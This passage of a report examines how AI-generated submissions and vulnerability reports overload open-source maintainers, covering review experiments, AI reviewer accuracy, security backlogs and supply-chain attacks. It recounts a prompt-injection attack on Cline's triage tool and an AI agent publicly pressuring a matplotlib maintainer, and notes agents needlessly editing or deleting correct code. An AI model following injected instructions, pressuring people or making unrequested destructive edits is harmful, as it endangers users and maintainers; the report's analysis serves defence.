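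AI can't be the main cause of all these losses, because the share of first-time contributors who returned to the runtime project within a year fell from about 40% in 2020 to 22% in 2024, before coding agents were common. Slow reviews may have discouraged some newcomers. Outsiders' pull requests to the runtime project took about twice as long to merge as maintainers' did, and in .NET MAUI, a related app toolkit, they took eight times as long.

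Pull request counts also miss some of the hardest work. Curl and the Linux kernel received large numbers of vulnerability reports through private channels, so none of the datasets described here would include them. A project could have an ordinary number of pull requests while its security team spent all its time on these reports.

Repeating the study of the 294 projects with 2026 data would show whether the increase remained modest after agents spread. It would be even more informative to add each project's private vulnerability reports to its submissions and divide the total by its number of active reviewers. If projects whose maintainers complain of overload had no more submissions and reports per reviewer than in 2023, other causes, such as longer reviews or lower morale, would become more likely.

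## Experiments on how well people and AI tools review code

Researchers measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting defects in code and counting the ones reviewers find. A count of merged pull requests doesn't show this. Experienced developers often miss about half of the defects, even in short programs.

### Planted defects

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Each program contained one to seven planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. Developers who worked without AI spent an average of 42 minutes on a program and found a median of 50% of the problems.

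Attention can also fade within a single review. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects in different files. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. Thirty-four people found one of the defects when its file came first, and only 18 found it when its file came last. The order made no significant difference for the other defect, so the effect may depend on the kind of mistake. Larger changes have more files to review, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people reviewed such changes less effectively.

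Reviewers also miss flaws that they know how to recognise. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an experiment in which people reviewed a change containing a vulnerability, and those who missed it looked again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect, but many found it once they knew it was there. Participants may expect planted defects, so they could be more alert than a maintainer on an ordinary day, but maintainers know their own code much better.

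Time pressure has mixed effects, according to *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research. In an experiment on manual testing, people under pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. In another, on reviewing written software requirements, people under pressure also found more defects per hour, and the drop in the total was small enough to be due to chance.

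Reviewing in a way that catches more defects per hour can still be bad for a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every change contains one defect, and that a maintainer catches it 60% of the time in a careful one-hour review and 35% of the time in a 20-minute review. Three quick reviews catch about one defect an hour, compared with 0.6 for the careful review. But if the maintainer merges each change after its review, almost two defects an hour get through with quick reviews, compared with 0.4 with careful ones.

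### When reviewers know that AI wrote the code

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When they knew a machine had written the code, they searched and checked more, and repaired it better.

More recent experiments found weaker effects. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer, or about 15 extra seconds on a 25-line passage. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same length whether or not it was labelled. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were no more thorough with labelled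 passages, although many said they had been. The researchers did not count the faults participants found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. Each piece came with a message stating whether its author had used AI, which the researchers varied at random. This statement did not change the engineers' ratings or the number of comments they wrote. But they rated identical code lower when the author's job title suggested a junior engineer. Maintainers might also mark down newcomers' code, though the experiment did not test this.

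Almost 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code. Some may not have noticed the message, whereas Khojah and colleagues highlighted their labels, which could explain part of the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that reviewers may stop noticing such labels once nearly every change carries one.

### AI-written changes that pass the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how many AI-written changes that pass automated tests would also satisfy a maintainer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real bugs. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the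 projects had merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, depending on the model. But they also rejected 32% of the human-written fixes, which their projects had previously accepted. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI-written fixes by 68%, the rate for human-written ones, and on that basis estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

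The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a fix: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The Decoder stresses that many refusals were for functional errors, not style. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced fewer fixes that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

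These models date from 2024 and 2025, so maintainers would probably reject fewer changes from current ones. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. But METR asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the AI. The maintainers could not run CI themselves, and they may have recognised some of the human-written fixes.

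### How accurate AI reviewers are

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. Most of the feature's comments were about style, typos and other minor issues.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each known to have introduced a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were discovered later. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took just under ten minutes on average and cost $2.97.

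The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that required knowledge of code elsewhere in the project. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private repositories, where such bugs were more common. People were better than the AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best model would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the bugs the model found to the ones that people caught without it, which assumes that people would search just as carefully with an AI review in front of them.

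Their benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because it checks only whether the AI found one known bug. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both missed bugs and false alarms on 90 agent-written changes to the Django web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those changes failed stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

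| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, about one in 11 of the changes that Opus accepts at medium effort would still be wrong.

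Some of these apparent mistakes may be defensible, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may require something that was not in the original issue. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the defect, so a maintainer who read those comments might have rejected the change.

False alarms also depend on the instructions. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. Haiku 4.5 edited the code needlessly in 64% of its runs, and Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did so in all of theirs. Fable removed the new feature in five of its 25 runs. When an external checker first reported that there was nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are too few to give precise rates, but an agent told to fix something may well find a problem where there is none.

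### Little evidence of time saved

In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, participants who started from a review written by GPT-4 took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 for those who started without one. A third group received a review that listed every problem planted in the code, and believed an AI had written it. They reported nearly all of the problems but took 57 minutes, partly because they had to read and check each comment. The differences in time could be due to chance, but neither kind of review saved time.

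Early company trials were also inconclusive. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found no conclusive evidence that AI review consistently saved time or effort. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said the tool saved them time, though some complained of incorrect or irrelevant comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, generally preferred to start from an AI review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

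Those tools are now old. In a more recent survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, none of these studies confirms the saving of more than 40% that maintainers estimated in the Linux Foundation's survey.

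### Checking less after a tool has looked

In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems, while people working alone reported a median of 50%. If people given GPT-4's reviews had reported everything it found and half of the remaining problems, they would have reported about 71%. Instead, they also reported a median of 50%. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but people evidently added little to what the AI had found.

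Reviewers who started from GPT-4's reviews concentrated on the lines that the AI had flagged. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for people who worked alone. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This would avoid steering them but would not save time.

Reviewers might check a change even less carefully after a tool has approved it. None of these experiments tests that directly by showing an approval to a random subset of reviewers and comparing how many defects they and the others miss. The closest evidence comes from observing people at work.

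At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The company deliberately let some changes skip human review, so carelessness doesn't explain the whole shift. The share of merged changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

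*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so easier reviews probably don't explain the change. But reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks, or to recognize which kinds of change they could safely trust. Without a count of the defects they let through, it is hard to tell whether they became complacent or had good reason to approve more.

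### Why AI reviewers may share blind spots

If similar models write and review a change, both may make the same mistake, such as misreading an unclear issue, because they were trained on much the same text and code. The reviewer would then accept the change because it matches its own misreading. Yang and colleagues also found that some AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions and code comments. An agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to describe its change misleadingly.

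A second reviewer helps most when it catches mistakes the first one misses. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They accepted 21 of the same wrong changes, compared with about 13 if their misses had been unrelated.

Some of this overlap probably comes from changes that are hard for any reviewer. The bugs that human reviewers had missed were also harder for Claude Opus 5, which found 64.2% of them, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.

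Memorization may be another cause. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the issue text alone. When its verdict seemed to be based on its memory of a fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved changes because they resembled the fix it remembered, though harder issues might also explain the difference. Other models trained on the same public code could have memorized the same fixes, but only Opus was tested for this.

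Shen and colleagues tested only Claude models as reviewers, on changes written by many different agents, so their results can't show whether a model is especially bad at reviewing work from its own family. Researchers could test this by having models from several companies write changes and review all of them, then checking whether each model misses more mistakes in changes from its own family.

### No experiment on months of overload

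None of these experiments tested reviewers under months of overload. Most participants reviewed a few pieces of code in one or a few sessions. METR's four maintainers reviewed an average of about 86 changes each, but they had no growing backlog. METR also paid them by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and excessive trust in automation.

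An experiment could randomly assign some maintainers a review queue they can keep up with and others more than they can review, for several months. With the maintainers' consent, researchers would plant known defects in a small share of the submissions and, before any release, remove those that got through. They would mainly measure the share of planted defects each group caught each month. They would also record the time spent on each review, the number of good changes rejected or closed unread, and whether detection recovered after a break like curl's in July.

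Some review queues should contain mostly worthless submissions and others mostly valid ones, because the two may tire reviewers differently. Researchers could also attach an AI approval to a random half of the submissions, including some with planted defects, to test whether reviewers check less carefully after a tool has approved a change.

Under standard statistical assumptions, the experiment would need about 390 planted defects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. If each maintainer reviewed code with ten of these defects, each group would need about 39 maintainers, and probably more because one person's reviews tend to be similar. Overload would mainly delay good changes if the overloaded group caught just as many defects but took longer to reach each submission, but more flawed code would also reach users if the group's catch rate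 fell.

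## How overloaded review weakens software supply-chain security

When maintainers can't keep up with reviews, the people who use their software may be at risk too. A dangerous flaw can stay unfixed because nobody has read the report about it, and harmful code can get in because nobody reviewed it properly. The evidence for these and other routes from overload to harm varies a lot. Here, a route is "documented" if it has led to harm in a known case, "plausible" if people have observed its parts separately but never together, and "speculative" if it depends on a step that nobody has observed.

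### Real flaws waiting in the queue

Long waits for real vulnerability reports are documented, but an attack caused by such a wait is only plausible. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once. If 200 reports arrive together and a team can check five a day, clearing them takes 40 working days, and a report of a serious flaw at a random place in the pile waits about 20 on average.

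Severity ratings on AI-generated reports are a poor guide to which ones the team should read first. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites a comparison in which the AI model Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those grades to 51.3%. If nine in ten reports are rated critical or high, reading those first barely shortens the queue. Robinson adds that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

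Even after a project has dealt with a flaw, a backlog at GitHub may delay the warning to users. GitHub runs a database of known vulnerabilities, and its Dependabot tool uses the entries to alert projects that rely on an affected package. Before an entry can trigger alerts, GitHub's staff must identify the package and versions it concerns. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports across the platform rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. In May the staff published 1,560 checked entries, more than five times their usual output, but still fell behind. Checks had already slowed to about a week in the spring, and many then took several weeks.

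GitHub acknowledges that these delays can leave users exposed for longer, though it gives no example of a resulting attack. The surge was largely valid work, since GitHub still granted 91% to 94% of CVE requests.

This problem existed before the surge in AI-generated contributions, when *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found 47 vulnerabilities that had CVEs but were missing from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Some popular projects were still vulnerable to such flaws.

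Other flaws may never be reported. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), an experienced researcher says he can't see himself continuing to report original research to certain bounty programmes because they treat him like someone with no track record. The threshold argument predicts that good reporters will leave, but nobody has counted how many have.

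### Flaws found but not fixed

The backlog of known, unfixed flaws is well documented. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model so that they can look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. These are the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
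|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic had therefore sent 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed about 12% of them.

Much of the waiting happens before a maintainer sees anything. The outside firms had not yet looked at 83% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic was holding back many confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Part of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company considers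 maintainers' existing workload when it contacts them, and its May update, quoted by longform.social, says some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, according to a copy of the totals from Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 21 more a day and maintainers fixed about three. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still open tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if no more arrived.

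The real backlog is probably smaller than that suggests. Some unchecked findings will be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing. Many of the reports are also recent, because Anthropic opened OSS-Scanner, which skips the outside check, only in October. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

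VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them new since early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen explains that the figure of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the vulnerability report. The higher number is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, although many users may not have installed the fixes yet.

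Other programmes have had a larger share of their findings fixed:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, after June 2026 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| KIberschutz, November 2026 | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

Through its Patch the Planet programme, the security company Trail of Bits sends maintainers patches as well as reports. Maintainers had merged 37 of these patches by late June, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The later total of 466 shows how much a ready-made patch can help, but Trail of Bits also lists 213 flaws with a fix that maintainers had not yet merged, nearly a third of all the flaws with a patch. More than 100 of the programme's reports concern a single project, Scapy, a Python tool for working with network traffic.

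Cornelißen's own site runs KIberschutz, a small German scanning service. He attributes its success to checking every finding and including proof before a maintainer sees the report. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference, since KIberschutz averaged eight and Anthropic about seven and a half. But Anthropic sent some maintainers far more than its average, including 45 findings to Stenberg in one email. KIberschutz's figures also come from the people who run it.

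GitHub and Microsoft have also tried checking AI findings before sending them to maintainers. In a pilot, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This protects maintainers' time, but real flaws may stay open during the checking.

### How likely attackers are to find the same flaws

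A flaw that only an honest finder knows about does no immediate harm, but an attacker may also find it before users have the fix. The true chance of this is unknown, but suppose for illustration that an attacker has a 2% chance each month of finding any given flaw. The risk is then 2% if the project takes one month to fix the flaw and about 11% if it takes six. If 50 such flaws each stayed open for six months, attackers would find five or six of them on average.

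Honest researchers do find the same flaws. In September VulnCheck identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to an earlier VulnCheck analysis, Aisle, the company that audited curl, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others are finding the flaws first, but some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice.

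Known attacks are still rare. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by early November and knew of attacks on only two of them. That is reassuring about the flaws with public records, but the count leaves out the thousands without one, and victims don't always discover how an attacker got in. Harm from the backlog is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that an attacker used a flaw while it sat in one of these queues.

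### What a published fix tells attackers

Fixing a flaw in open-source software can briefly make users less safe. The code is public, so anyone can compare the versions before and after the fix. The change often shows where the flaw was and roughly how to trigger it, which helps attackers target users who have not yet updated.

AI makes this comparison faster. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a warning from six writers for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, that models which find and patch flaws can also help to build attacks. The six writers doubt that limiting the best security models to trusted users will prevent this, because general-purpose models keep improving.

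Updating is slow when software consists of many components, because each needs its own patch and release, in sequence. If a fix has to pass through four components and each takes a week to publish a new version, users of the final product get the fix about a month after it becomes public, or about three months if overloaded maintainers take three weeks each.

Sometimes a security fix never reaches users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that maintainers added to a project's main code but not to the released versions people run. These gaps used to be very hard to find, but attackers and researchers can now find them easily. Copying a fix into older versions is tedious, and a tired team may well put it off.

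GitHub's database can give attackers a similar head start. Entries that staff have not yet checked are public, but they don't trigger Dependabot alerts. During the delays of spring 2026, an attacker who read them could have learned of a flaw weeks before many affected users did.

Maintainers can reduce the risk by keeping a fix secret until just before a release, as curl does for its most serious flaws, although it now handles minor ones in public. But by convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after about 90 days. This deadline is meant to protect users by preventing projects from ignoring reports forever. GitHub says the arrangement is under strain from the volume of reports, the overlap between them and slop that looks like genuine reports. If a project can't fix a flaw within 90 days, attackers may learn the details before users have a fix.

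### Flaws that AI reports have removed

Still, AI tools have helped fix many real flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Lightwell has remediated another 400 flaws.

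These flaws were in the code before any AI tool found them, and some had been there for years. A long list of unfixed flaws therefore doesn't mean software has become less safe since the scans began. A private report makes users less safe only if it leaks or takes maintainers' time away from a more dangerous problem. Otherwise, it gives the project a chance to fix the flaw before an attacker finds it.

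If the people who report flaws stopped looking for them, attackers would keep searching with tools that have improved just as quickly. Anthropic says language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The case for reporting serious flaws is therefore strong even when maintainers are overloaded. It is much weaker for minor flaws that attackers are unlikely to use, because the reports take almost as much work to check and the fixes protect very few people.

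### Approving harmful changes in a hurry

A tired reviewer could also let a harmful change into the code. This is plausible because reviewers miss many planted defects even when they aren't rushed, and those who see many agent-written changes approve more of them over time. But there is no well-established case of a maintainer merging malicious code because of a flood of AI submissions.

An older test gives some reason for optimism. In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers used false names to submit a handful of patches to the Linux kernel, most of them deliberately flawed, to see whether reviewers would notice. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board investigated the following year and concluded that kernel developers had caught or ignored all the flawed patches. But the kernel has unusually experienced reviewers, and they were not yet dealing with today's volume.

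Malicious pull requests also seem rare among those that annoy maintainers. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers suspected malice in only three of the 1,786 pull requests flagged as slop. The warning signs they describe include unexplained binary files, which a reviewer can't easily read, and suspicious new dependencies.

But attackers are unlikely to send slop, because someone who wants to slip harmful code into a project will try to make the change small, tidy and useful. Maintainers also gave no reason for flagging many of the pull requests, so a few more suspicions may have gone unrecorded. The figure is good evidence that most slop is sent without harmful intent, but weak evidence about what a hurried reviewer might miss elsewhere in the queue.

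### Tired maintainers and the xz backdoor

Attackers have taken over projects from tired or uninterested maintainers, although the known cases predate the surge in AI-generated contributions. The most serious case involved xz, a set of data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid.

According to a timeline compiled by the programmer Russ Cox, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz in late 2021. In the spring of 2022, strangers complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to add another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan had been helping and might take on a larger role. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish releases.

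In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The accounts that complained had almost no other history, and many investigators believe they were part of the plan.

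The pressure worked because the complaints were partly true. Collin was slow to respond, and the project did need help. An overloaded maintainer today is in the same position, and planted complaints are hard to distinguish from the many genuine ones. AI could also write the complaints. An AI agent has already attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, putting public pressure on someone who had said no.

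In an earlier case from 2018, the developer Dominic Tarr was under no pressure when he handed event-stream, a popular JavaScript package he no longer used, to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer added a component that tried to steal cryptocurrency. Tarr explained that he got nothing from maintaining the package, and the same is true of many volunteers who now face more reports than ever.

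Maintainers have become more suspicious since the attack on xz. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, announced that people who had done little for a popular project had emailed asking to become its maintainers. The foundation refused. Jazzband, the Python collective, closed partly because its founder no longer felt able to give newcomers access. This caution makes another attack like the one on xz less likely, but it also leaves tired maintainers with less help.

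### Contribution histories built by AI

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning Collin's trust. An AI agent could produce a similar record of useful patches much faster, and in many projects at once. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an agent called Kai Gritun that had opened about 100 pull requests in 95 repositories within roughly two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them, including some in widely used projects. The agent's GitHub profile didn't identify it as an AI. Socket found nothing malicious in the code, and the agent seemed to be advertising paid services.

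Getting patches merged is much easier than getting the authority to merge other people's. Nobody has shown that an attacker used an AI-generated contribution history to gain control of a project, so this route remains speculative. Maintainers choosing a successor usually want long discussions, good judgement about other people's changes and perhaps a video call. Current agents can manage some of this, but a false identity becomes harder to keep up the longer people work with it.

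Even so, AI improves a patient attacker's odds. Suppose a fake contributor has a 1% chance of gaining control of a project. An attacker with 100 such identities in different projects has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because one exposed identity could lead investigators to the others. But attackers once had to do years of work for each attempt, and that requirement probably protected small projects more than their maintainers' vigilance did.

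### Triage tools that follow strangers' instructions

Overloaded projects increasingly use AI tools to sort incoming issues, and attackers can exploit these tools. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, and it can't always tell the two apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone writes an issue containing their own instructions, which the model may follow. The attacker might get a report ignored or moved to the front of the queue if the tool can only apply labels, but may be able to make it run commands of their choosing if it has that ability.

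The maintainers of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, used a Claude-based tool to triage issues. The tool could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for it to read. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take control of the tool by opening a malicious issue, then exploit further weaknesses in Cline's build system to reach the credentials the project used to publish its software.

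Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but received no useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage tool within hours. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but left one working. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

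The damage was limited because OpenClaw is an ordinary program that many people install on purpose. The attacker could have used the same access to publish something far more harmful.

The Cline attack is also the closest known case of harm after a real vulnerability report went unanswered. Khan waited more than five weeks for a reply, and an earlier one would probably have prevented the attack. But no public evidence shows that Cline's team missed the report because it had too many others to review. Cline also has a company behind it, so it is not a typical overloaded volunteer project.

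Projects can avoid most of this danger by not letting a triage tool run commands or access a build system that holds credentials. These limits make the tool less useful, since a person must then carry out its recommendations. A maintainer who adopts AI triage out of exhaustion may not have the time to set them carefully.

### Attacks through trusted accounts

Better review of strangers' contributions would not have stopped the spread of some of the largest recent attacks. In September 2025 a self-copying program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud spread through the npm library of JavaScript packages. It stole credentials from developers' computers and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported more than 500 affected packages, and a second version of the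 worm infected hundreds more that November.

The worm spread without a maintainer approving a pull request, because it published from accounts that already had permission. Even the xz backdoor was added after Jia Tan had become a trusted maintainer. These cases are a good reason to doubt that floods of submissions are the main threat to the software supply chain. A project that uses all its spare time to screen newcomers could still be compromised through one stolen password.

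But attackers sometimes use a stranger's submission to reach a trusted account. PostHog, a company that makes open-source analytics software, was one of the first victims of the November worm. PostHog says the attacker opened a pull request that caused an automated workflow to run the attacker's code, which then stole a credential. More careful human review would not have prevented the theft, because the workflow ran before anyone had approved the change and failed to keep a stranger's code away from the project's credentials.

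Tiredness may also make trusted accounts easier to steal. About a week before the first worm, an attacker sent a fake security email to Josh Junon, who maintained several of npm's most popular packages, and used his login details to publish malicious versions. Junon apologised and said he had had a stressful week. That is one person's remark, and he didn't blame a backlog of contributions. Still, a maintainer who receives dozens of urgent security messages a week has less time to examine each one, and a convincing fake is harder to spot among them.

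After these attacks, GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter rules for publishing packages, including stronger login checks and credentials that expire sooner. These rules protect users even when a maintainer is too busy to review anything carefully. But maintainers still have to change how they publish, and many popular packages have only one maintainer.

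## How projects decide what to read and what to turn away

Overloaded projects can save maintainers' time by rejecting some submissions before anyone reads them closely. Before a maintainer looks at a submission, it may have to pass rules on who can contribute, limits on the number of submissions, requirements for disclosure or proof, automated tests and an AI review. The earliest filters save the most time but use the least information about the work, so they can easily reject good submissions.

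### What popular projects' rules say about AI

Most projects with a policy on AI accept AI-written code under certain conditions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9% banned it. About two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. The policies were stricter about AI-written comments, which 27.8% banned and about half as many allowed.

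In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the rules of 67 well-known projects and communities as of February 2026 and the reasons maintainers gave for them. They identified three main approaches.

| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI-assisted work under special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp, which runs language models, allows AI only as an assistant and requires disclosure |
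| Refuse AI-written work | 14 | QEMU, which simulates computer hardware, declines it because its copyright status is unclear |
| Apply the same quality rules to all work | 13 | curl has the same licensing and quality requirements with or without AI |

The groups overlap because 23 of the projects combined more than one approach. The researchers started from GitHub's most popular repositories and followed links to other projects with AI rules, so these proportions don't represent open source as a whole. They described 12 strategies and the drawbacks of each, but did not test whether the rules work or how consistently maintainers enforce them.

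Yang and colleagues advise projects to identify which problem they have before choosing rules. A project that lacks reviewers may not need special rules for AI, because limiting the size and number of changes would help whether people or AI wrote them. Those limits would not help a project worried about copyright.

### Who may submit

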